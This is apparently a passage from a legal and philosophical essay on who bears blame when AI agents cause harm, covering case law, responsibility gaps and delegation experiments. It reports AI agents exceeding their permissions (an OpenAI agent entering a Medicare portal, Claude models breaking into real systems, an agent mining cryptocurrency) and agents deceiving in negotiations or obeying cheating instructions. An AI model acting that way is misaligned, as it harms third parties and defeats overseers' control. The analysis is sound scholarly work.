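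All hundred of the southern factory's victims can prove that it made them ill, but none of the northern factory's three hundred possible victims can prove the same, so under the usual rule the northern factory pays nothing. Its managers are no less to blame than the southern managers, because they knew the same things, added the same risk and had the same bad reason. The other causes of the disease make the northern factory's victims harder to identify, but they did not give its managers any better reason to do without filters.

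This is true even if outcomes affect how much blame people deserve. Both factories made about a hundred people ill, and in the north we don't know which hundred. The case of a single victim is harder. If the landlord chose the 3% agent over the 2% one and his tenant was hurt, he may have caused the injury or made no difference. Someone who thinks, as Duff does, that results matter can't say exactly how much he has to answer for. But we can still judge his decision to accept an extra percentage point of risk, because what he believed and why he acted are the same either way.

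Criminal law can often punish the decision to act without establishing what harm it caused. Burrage was still guilty of selling heroin, a crime that carried up to 20 years in prison whether or not the heroin had killed anyone.

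## Acting through a machine that chooses its own means

The woman in case A tells her agent whom to injure but not how. The agent chooses the method and the timing, and she may learn about both only afterwards. Her lawyer could therefore raise causation again and argue that the agent's choice, not hers, put the man in hospital. That argument might work if the agent were human.

### Innocent agents and free choices

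Under the rule of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who doesn't understand what is happening is guilty as if they had done it alone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) retells the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she didn't know the apple was poisoned, Saunders was guilty of murder and she was not. The rule also covers people whom the law does not hold responsible. A man who sends a nine-year-old into a shop to steal is himself the thief, because in England a child under ten cannot commit a crime.

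When another person makes a free and informed choice to act, the law usually treats that person as the cause of what follows. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) reports that the House of Lords held that someone who supplies a drug in this way is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult. According to LawTeacher's *R v Kennedy*, the Lords reasoned that criminal law should respect free will and treat an adult of sound mind as autonomous. Kennedy had supplied an illegal drug, but in law Bosque caused his own death.

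This rule can help people with very bad motives. In 2019 a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, who had probably died from taking a sedative with whisky. Field had provided the whisky, and the jury must have been sure that he wanted Farquhar to die. At an earlier appeal, judges held that Farquhar's decision to drink was not an informed one, because he did not know what Field intended. The Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed in April and quashed the conviction, partly because Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was choosing to do. It ordered a retrial but allowed the prosecution to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the law may change again.

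### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

An AI agent is in some ways more like Bosque than like Saunders's wife, because it makes a plan, tries something else when the plan fails, and can surprise the person who started it.

But Bosque's act broke the chain because it was free, deliberate and informed, which is the test in *Kennedy*. The likelihood of the act is not part of that test. Bosque had asked for the heroin, so Kennedy could have been almost certain that he would inject it. Conversely, a man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose on his enemy may have no idea whether it will bite, but if it does, nobody thinks that the dog's decision excuses him. The agent's one-in-six success rate therefore cannot turn it into an independent actor.

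The law has two good reasons for giving human choices this effect, and neither applies to current AI systems. One is respect for people's right to run their own lives, even badly. The other is that the law can usually hold someone else responsible. If a third person had knowingly injected Bosque, a court could have convicted that person, but no court can convict an AI agent.

Several writers treat AI systems as innocent agents. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks even this description treats them as too independent. An innocent agent is a person whom someone uses like an instrument, whereas an AI system "is an instrument", at least for now. On his view, the woman injures the man directly, as she would with a gun. He accepts that the choice of description rarely matters, because she is guilty as a perpetrator either way.

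A person who causes harm through an AI agent would gain little even if a court treated the agent as a free adult. Someone who hires a willing thug is an accessory to his crime, and English law punishes accessories like main offenders. She would escape only if the agent were free enough to break the chain of causation but not enough of a person to commit a crime to which she could be an accessory. There seems to be little reason to design the law that way.

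People further along the causal chain can still affect whether it breaks. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. One agent tried to hire someone to meet its user in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. If the woman's agent pays a courier to deliver a dangerous parcel and he doesn't know what is in it, he is an innocent agent like Saunders's wife. If the agent dares the man to climb a cliff that he knows is crumbling, *Field* suggests that his own decision causes his fall. But if the agent assures him that the cliff is sound, his decision is not informed and does not break the chain.

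### Three landlords

The woman's instruction was plainly criminal. People also give agents vaguer instructions, or perfectly proper ones, and harm follows anyway. Suppose three landlords each put an agent in charge of the heating in a block of flats. In each building, the agent turns off an elderly tenant's radiators during a cold week, and he goes to hospital with hypothermia. Only the instructions differ:

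- **Harris** told his agent to make the tenant ill.
- **Moore** told his agent to get the tenant to move out by Christmas "by any means".
- **Webb** told his agent to cut the fuel bill while keeping every flat warm.

Harris is in the same position as the woman in case A. He intended the tenant to become ill and started the agent for that purpose. It doesn't matter that the idea of using the radiators came from the agent.

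Moore's case is harder to judge. He wanted an empty flat, and the agent could have got him one lawfully by offering the tenant money to leave. By Duff's test of failure, Moore did not aim at an injury, because he would have been satisfied if the tenant had left unhurt. But he may have intended an injury conditionally. In *Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court discussed bank robbers who carry guns and hope not to need them. A jury may still find that they intend to shoot if they meet resistance. Similarly, a jury could find that Moore intended the agent to hurt the tenant if nothing gentler worked.

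The jury could also find that "by any means" was a thoughtless cliché. Krook suggests that a user is responsible for a worse crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. English law once applied that rule to accomplices, but *Jogee* rejected it and made foresight only evidence of intention. If the jury isn't sure that Moore intended harm, he may still have been reckless. An agent that injures one tenant in a thousand under ordinary instructions might injure one in twenty when its user removes every limit. If Moore realized this, he knowingly made injury much more likely in order to get an empty flat.

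Webb did not want the tenant to be cold and told the agent to prevent it. Whether he is at fault depends on what he knew about the agent and what he did with that knowledge. If the agent had switched off radiators before and he left it running, he knowingly took a risk. If it had run safely through two winters and an engineer had checked it, he may just have been unlucky. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in cases like Webb's.

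### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined and simplified, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can foresee and control everything it does.
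3. So some of the harm that learning machines cause is harm for which no human being is responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias supports the second premise by pointing out that a learning machine changes after it leaves the factory. Its maker is then "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang 2026, *Operational Agency*). Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

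Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that blaming the programmers would be unfair because the machine has learned to make decisions they didn't program. Nor would it be fair to blame the commanding officer, who didn't choose the target. He adds that punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

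The first premise is the weakest. Webb couldn't control what his agent would do on a particular night, but he did control whether to use it, what it could switch off, and whether anyone checked on the tenants. He could also know that it was unpredictable. A father who leaves his baby with a stranger he has just met on a bus can't defend himself by saying that he had no idea what the stranger would do, because that is why he shouldn't have left the baby. In the same way, choosing to deploy an unpredictable system can be the blameworthy act. Several people may share the blame, as Hilbert's layers of responsibility allow.

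Sparrow could answer that this makes Webb responsible for a gamble and not for freezing an old man. This is true, and it affects how much blame Webb deserves. If a human caretaker had turned off the radiators knowing what would happen, the caretaker would deserve far more blame than a landlord who had been careless in hiring him. When a machine replaces the caretaker, that larger share of blame disappears. But no person chose to freeze the tenant, so there may be no one else to blame. When a rotten tree falls on a tenant, we blame the landlord for neglecting it and don't look for another culprit.

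If Webb took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. The tenant may still need compensation, but blameless accidents happen without AI too. A more serious gap arises when a crime requires intention or knowledge, as fraud does. If Webb's agent had invented repair bills and sent them to the tenants, Webb would not be guilty of fraud merely because he had chosen the agent carelessly. A legislature could fill that gap by creating a new offence, without needing a new theory of responsibility.

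### What the legal proposals would decide

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that laws requiring intent could give people who use AI a kind of immunity, so they would judge the people who design, deploy and use AI by objective standards. A court might ask whether Webb took reasonable care, or presume that he intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of his actions. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether the company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of examining each of its model's outputs.

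This works well for compensation, but presuming intention would be a bad rule for serious crimes, because Webb, who was merely careless, could become as guilty as Harris. The House of Lords adopted something like it for murder in *DPP v Smith* (1961), so that a jury could convict a man who had not foreseen serious injury if a reasonable person would have. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay keep closer to ordinary criminal law and would ask whether the decision to deploy a system was reckless. They also ran two experiments, one in which AI agents kept pursuing their goals as obstacles increased, and another in which negotiating agents sometimes used deception without being told to. They argue that such evidence makes it harder for deployers to claim ignorance, and that refusing to test a system in a high-risk setting could amount to wilful blindness.

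The evidence is stronger against developers than against Webb. Published experiments may show what a landlord ought to know about AI agents, which bears on negligence, but recklessness requires that he actually knew it. A developer that runs such tests can hardly deny knowing the results. Gervais and Nay also see a role for endangerment offences in high-risk settings, but they think civil liability and regulation will often be better than punishment.

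Coco shows that a commander's guilt can depend on the grade of fault a court requires. He imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The International Criminal Court usually requires that the accused meant a result or knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". A general who thought there was a one-in-six chance of such a mistake would not meet that standard. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so it could have found him guilty.

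Mukherjee and Chang propose a way of collecting evidence called "operational agency". A court would study how the system pursued goals, what it predicted and what safeguards it had, as proxies for intent, foresight and reasonable care. A diagram would connect these proxies to the choices of developers, deployers and users. The AI would not become a legal person. The method could help a court discover who removed a safeguard, but the proxies need careful handling. If the logs showed that Webb's agent had calculated that the tenant would fall ill, that would be good evidence that its developer should have included a check, but no evidence that Webb knew the tenant would fall ill or wanted it to happen.

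Krook is the most pessimistic about present law. For each of five scenarios, he asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any hired worker would be liable, which gives 20 answers. Only one is a clear yes, ten depend on matters such as knowledge, and nine are no. This count makes the problem look bigger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers concern the AI agent itself, which, like any other tool, cannot be liable. Krook also counts people rather than crimes, so a burglary with a guilty user and an innocent developer would add a negative answer even though someone is liable for the crime. But his main example is a real problem. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme that the user never wanted. Krook proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI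 system's safeguards.

None of these writers discusses the three landlords, but their proposals would probably lead to these results:

| Proposal | Harris (told it to harm) | Moore ("by any means") | Webb (asked for nothing unlawful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Liable | Liable if the injury was foreseeable | Liable if he took too little care, or under strict liability |
| Gervais and Nay | Guilty of an intentional crime | Probably reckless | Reckless only if he knew of a serious risk; otherwise a civil matter |
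| Coco, using the International Criminal Court's standard | Guilty as a direct perpetrator | Guilty only if he meant the harm or knew it would follow | Not guilty |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Fault lies with Harris | Fault lies mainly with Moore's instruction | Fault lies with whoever left out the safeguard |
| Krook, on present law | Guilty | Depends on what he intended | Nobody is guilty |

The writers all hold Harris responsible. Much of their disagreement about Webb arises because they have different branches of law in mind. He could, for example, owe the tenant damages without being guilty of any crime.

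### California's ban on one defence

In California, defendants sued for damages over harm allegedly caused by an AI system can no longer argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. It began as a bill called AB 316, which passed its final vote in the state Assembly 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

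The bill's original version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained little more than this ban. The enacted text adds that defendants may still use any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may show that someone else was partly at fault. The wording is slightly odd, because defendants must normally prove an affirmative defence, whereas the person suing must usually prove causation and foreseeability. The section probably doesn't change who must prove what, since it only preserves what defendants could already argue.

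If Webb's building were in Los Angeles, the statute would bar him from arguing that he is not liable because the agent acted on its own. He could still argue that he tested it for two winters and that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Both claims are part of the responsibility-gap argument. The tenant would also have to establish a ground of liability, such as negligence. The ban concerns claims for damages, so it would not affect a criminal trial.

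The ban is still useful because it stops a defendant from treating the machine's autonomy as an excuse in itself, and moves the argument to what people could have foreseen and prevented.

### Two incidents in 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. According to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said that the retrieved data included aggregate statistics and file names, and that it had no sign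 of access to patients' personal details.

Nobody seems to have aimed at this. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It is also unclear whether the agent broke in, since Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the website suggest the site may have left the data open to visitors. But on the government's account, OpenAI was in Webb's position, because it set a harmless task and the agent carried it out in a way that was not allowed.

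Negligence law doesn't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact event that caused the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. Before June, OpenAI could hardly have predicted that an agent would enter the Medicare portal on this date, but the equivalent question is whether it could have foreseen that an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards might enter some system without permission.

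OpenAI probably could have foreseen the breach. Krook wrote, before it happened, that a developer "did not foresee the misaligned behaviour" of an agent that commits a crime unprompted. But the same paper lists real examples of such behaviour, including an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training when nobody had asked it to. OpenAI also runs its agents a huge number of times, and found the Medicare incident while reviewing "billions" of test and training runs. If each run had only a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach, three billion runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one.

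OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. From then on, the company knew that its agents could do this, so recklessness would have been much easier to prove if it had run another one under the same conditions. It also had a simpler duty to tell the Australians. It emailed them about four weeks later, on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agent's randomness does not explain that delay.

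Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which the company asked Claude models to attack computer systems. The models were told the targets were simulated, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the targets were real.

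In law, any recklessness would have to be the fault of Anthropic's staff. They seem to have been more like an actor who fires what he believes is a prop gun. He doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but the gun could obviously hold a real bullet, so someone has to check it. It was similarly foreseeable that a model told to break into systems would break into real ones if it could reach them. The random draws inside the model mattered less than a human mistake that an ordinary check might have caught. Once Anthropic began disclosing these incidents on 30 July, other companies also had less excuse for not checking.

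Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. But the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The offence would apply when a company's AI model does something harmful and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

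As described, the offence would apply to the company that developed Webb's agent but not to Webb. It doesn't seem to require proof that anyone at the company intended or foresaw the particular harm. A trial over something like the Medicare breach would then be mostly about precautions, such as whether it was reasonable to give an agent internet access without its usual safeguards.

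## How people behave and assign blame when a machine stands between

The landlord who told his agent to get a tenant out "by any means" never had to mention an injury or cause one himself. That might make it easier for him to do something he would otherwise refuse to do, and it might make a jury more forgiving. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly with small sums of money instead of injuries.

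### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the first main study, 597 people each watched ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point on the reported rolls. Reporting a one as a six therefore earned an extra five cents. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of reporting:

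| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| By rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| By example | Trained the machine on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | about 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and about half of those offered it did. Their rates of honesty were close to those in the table. Over the two studies, only 12–16% of people who used the dial were honest. Less honest people might have been more willing to delegate in the second study, but that can't explain the first study's results, because people were assigned at random.

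The dial made it easy to slip into dishonesty, because only one of its seven settings gave accurate reports and choosing any other meant asking for some cheating. But between a third and a half of the dishonest group cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of counting cheats.

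The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because someone who writes "if it lands on one, report six" can't pretend not to know what the machine will do. People may find it easier to lie through a machine even when the lie is explicit. They may also find it easier to write one dishonest rule in advance than to look at a real die and misreport it each time.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a language model and a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants had to declare money they had earned, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but reliable difference. Delegating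 the cheating may matter more than whether it is delegated to a machine or a human.

Human agents obeyed instructions to cheat much less often than GPT-4 did. When told to cheat fully at dice, humans obeyed 42% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing, and GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In the tax experiment, the rates were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. These obedience rates are out of date because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the others tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). The findings about the dial are still current because they concern the people giving instructions and involved no language model.

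### Uncertainty or a polite label?

One explanation for the dial's effect is that its users don't know exactly what the machine will do, and so can avoid thinking of themselves as cheats. If so, unpredictability itself encourages wrongdoing.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested this on 788 people with the same kind of dial. Half of them could see a table showing what the machine would report at each setting. They looked at 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for people without the table, and predicted the machine's reports more accurately. But the table did not significantly change how much people cheated. On a scale from 1 (fully accurate) to 7 (always six), the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it.

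Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, though 20% set the dial to maximum cheating.

This suggests that people were comfortable with the false reports as long as nobody called them cheating. But some participants may not have thought they were cheating. If researchers running a paid task offer you a dial marked "maximize profit", you might reasonably think you are allowed to use it. Participants did rate a high setting as more permissible under the neutral labels. If some of them thought it was allowed, the 15% figure makes people look more dishonest than they are.

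Either way, uncertainty was not what made people cheat here. However, the table only removed ignorance about the totals. Each setting always gave the same total, so chance played no part, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to use a machine that would cheat on one run in six.

### Easing one's conscience

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. The first player had $10 and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35% of players chose to do it, and they gave significantly less. These players were disproportionately prosocial, meaning that they generally care about what others get. This counts against the explanation that people who meant to be stingy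 were simply more likely to involve the AI, and it fits the idea that players used ChatGPT to feel less bad about keeping the money.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 people could choose between two donations or leave the choice to a delegate. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. In the first experiment, 17% left the choice to the delegate when it was an AI, and 6.75% did when it was another participant. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

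Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the AI is competent so that they can hand over responsibility to it. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5), but only if they could delegate to an AI.

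The delegators' own explanations fit this less well. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 44% gave responsibility as a reason, though this group had fewer than thirty people. It is also hard to call delegating misbehaviour here, since both donations were good ones. The experiment shows that people like to hand hard choices to an AI, but not that they use one to do harm.

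### Do observers blame the person less?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people ten picture puzzles. Each person then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. The delegate was either a fellow participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant got extra money only if that answer was right.

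Participants then said how they would treat the person who had decided for them, for each possible decision and result. They could add up to €4 to that person's pay or take up to €4 away. After a wrong answer, the average adjustments were these:

| Available delegate | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

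People who delegated to the algorithm did 44 cents better than people who had failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference. Those who delegated to a person did only 10 cents better, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

These numbers give only weak support for that conclusion. The study compared delegators with non-delegators separately for each kind of delegate, and did not test whether 44 cents was reliably more than 10. Judging from the reported p-values, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more than non-delegators after a right answer. This was not significant either, but it hints that participants may have approved of using the algorithm in general, rather than excusing delegators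 when it got the answer wrong.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found much larger differences in how people judge the user of an AI system. In their stories, an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In one study, about 160 people read one of three versions and rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100:

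| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told the AI to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The first user ordered a crime, like the landlord who told his agent to make a tenant ill, while the second made an innocent request for money. Any court would distinguish between them, so the drop from 87 to 50 doesn't show that people are more lenient toward those who act through machines. If anything, 50 seems harsh for the second user.

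Participants' judgments in another of Carro and Lagnado's studies are harder to defend. This time the AI was described as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who only asked for money received an average blame rating of 28.2, compared with 49.7 in the earlier study, although the user had done nothing different. Splitting the AI made little difference when the user had ordered the hack. The two studies used different participants and slightly different stories, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a defence lawyer might help a client by describing the software in detail.

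Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They seem to have divided responsibility among the humans, even though the instructions didn't require it to add up to a fixed total.

### Why some experiments find more responsibility

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, describe a two-member team at a bank that makes a mistake over loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member is human, the other is either an AI system or another human, and nobody knows which of them caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

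Participants consistently assigned more blame to a person whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. In the first study, people who imagined themselves in the team assigned themselves 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In the second, where they judged somebody else over a minor filing error, the figures were 65.0 and 53.8. Participants also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

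The slider could produce this result without anyone blaming the human more. Suppose you think two human colleagues each deserve 40 out of 100 in blame for a mistake. You would put the slider in the middle, at 50. If one of them were instead an AI that you think deserves 20, you would put the slider at 67, because the human now has two thirds of the total blame, even though you still think she deserves 40. Carro and Lagnado avoided this problem by asking about each party separately.

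The stories also differ in the person's role. The bank employee worked alongside the AI and might have made the mistake herself, whereas the user who asked for money had no part in the hacking. It makes sense to suspect the employee more when the AI had little autonomy, and to blame the user less when the AI chose a criminal method on its own.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a result that seems harder to reconcile with leniency. It describes a game in which one player lends money and the other decides whether to repay it. Borrowers were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the lending decision, and less likely still if the delegate was an algorithm. They explained that the lender had made little effort. But these borrowers were deciding what they owed for a favour rather than judging a harm, and a favour seems smaller if a machine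 did it. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, delegating could be considerate, since a person who was bad at puzzles could help the other participant by letting the algorithm answer.

### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew when making it. Psychologists call this outcome bias. If this bias is strong, people will judge the same reckless use of an AI system much more harshly when it happens to hurt somebody.

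Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, tested whether a machine changes this. One player, the agent, either chose how much of another player's money to invest or let an algorithm choose. The investment had a one-in-three chance of a large profit and otherwise lost everything put into it. The owner could then reward the agent with up to 50 points or take up to 50 away. Some owners did this before they knew the result and others afterwards.

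Ismagilova's *Human technology interaction* (2023), a doctoral thesis, reports an earlier version of the study, with 901 participants. Owners who did not yet know the result gave agents 20.6 points on average, compared with about 32.4 after a success and about 11.4 after a failure. The agents had no control over whether the investment paid off, so luck changed what they received by about 21 points. Whether the agent or the algorithm had chosen the investment made no significant difference.

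The algorithm picked at random from choices that human agents had made in an earlier session, so it was no better or worse at investing than people were, which makes the comparison fairer. This random selection may also explain why owners did not treat the algorithm as a separate culprit. People might put more of the blame on a system that appears to reason and plan.

Whether or not outcomes should affect blame, they make it harder to measure how people judge users of AI. If the machine causes harm in every case an experiment presents, participants may be reacting mostly to the harm. They might judge the same user quite differently after a run in which nothing happens, which is the result five times in six.

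### Fair judgment or bias?

If people blame the woman in case A less for injuring a man through an AI agent than they would if she had used another method, they might be right. They may assume that the agent was unlikely to succeed, or that she gave it only a vague instruction and didn't expect violence. Someone who takes a smaller risk, or doesn't foresee the harm, can deserve less blame. But people might also be treating the agent as a second wrongdoer who takes some of the guilt off her. In that case, using an agent would be an easy way for her to seem less blameworthy than she is.

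None of the experiments above can separate these explanations, because none of them deliberately varied the odds of harm, and most changed several other things at once. A better experiment would vary three things independently:

- **The odds.** Participants would learn that the method works one time in six, or five times in six. Engelmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned less blame when the link between an act and a harm was weak or indirect. If an experimenter doesn't state the odds, participants may guess that an AI is less reliable and blame its user less for that reason.
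- **The instruction.** The woman would say either "injure him" or "get him out of my way". The story would also have to state what she wanted and expected, since a vague instruction matters mainly as evidence of her state of mind. An attacker who is vague in order to protect herself is no better than one who is blunt.
- **The intermediary.** She would use an AI agent, a hired thug or a booby trap with a spinner that decides whether it goes off. The thug is a poor comparison on his own, because he can refuse and is himself to blame if he doesn't. Nobody blames a spinner, and it can have exactly the same odds as the agent.

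This gives twelve versions of the story (2 × 2 × 3). With a hundred people reading each, the study needs 1,200 participants. They should rate each party on a separate scale, and half of them should read that the man was unhurt.

If people blamed the woman with the AI agent less than the woman with the spinner, even though both wanted the same injury and had the same chance of causing it, the difference would be hard to justify. If the difference disappeared once participants knew the odds and what each woman wanted, those who had been more lenient were probably making reasonable guesses about facts the experimenters had left out. Even a clear bias would not show which judgment was wrong, because people might be fair to the woman with the AI agent and too hard on the one with the spinner.

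So far there is little sign that people exploit this leniency by using machines to escape punishment. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, which is not a significant difference. Ismagilova's agents were no more likely to use the algorithm when they knew owners would judge them after seeing the result. The people who cheated with the dial faced no punishment, so if using the machine protected them from anything, it was probably their own disapproval.

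Choosing a machine can also change how likely the wrong is. Human agents asked to cheat fully at dice did so 42% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Someone who picks the machine because it is less likely to refuse makes the wrong more likely, which is a reason to blame them more.

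## Whether exposing someone to a risk is itself a wrong

Suppose the agent in case A fails and the man never hears about it. The woman is guilty of an attempt, but it is less obvious that she has done anything to him, because his day went exactly as it would have without her. The same is true of the old man who got through the winter in the landlord's building, and of the millions of people who used the company's service unharmed.

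*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, hears a click and never does it again. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because the harm doesn't happen and the person in danger never knows about it. Most people would still say that the housemate has a complaint. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) lists signs that the game violates her rights. Anyone could use force to stop it, the state could punish it, and no amount of pleasure for the player would justify it. People may therefore have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed.

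### How small a risk?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks how small a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. He considers a limit based on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But in the natural-rights tradition he discusses, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If we value a life at £10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has the same expected cost as that theft.

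A person who makes toast takes a small risk of killing a neighbour, since the toaster could start a fire. A right against all risk would therefore forbid making toast and, even more clearly, driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this problem seems to defeat the supposed right unless someone can say how large a risk must be before the right applies.

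If the right covered only risks above one in 500,000, it would allow making toast but not ordinary Russian roulette. But Smith imagines a player who picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000, below the limit, yet it still seems permissible to wrestle the gun away from him.

A threshold also makes it too easy to avoid violating rights by spreading a risk over many people. In an example that Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning his neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though the man should expect dumping in the river to poison a thousand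 times as many people. The company in case C is in the same position as the man at the river, and with a threshold it could keep adding users indefinitely without violating anyone's rights.

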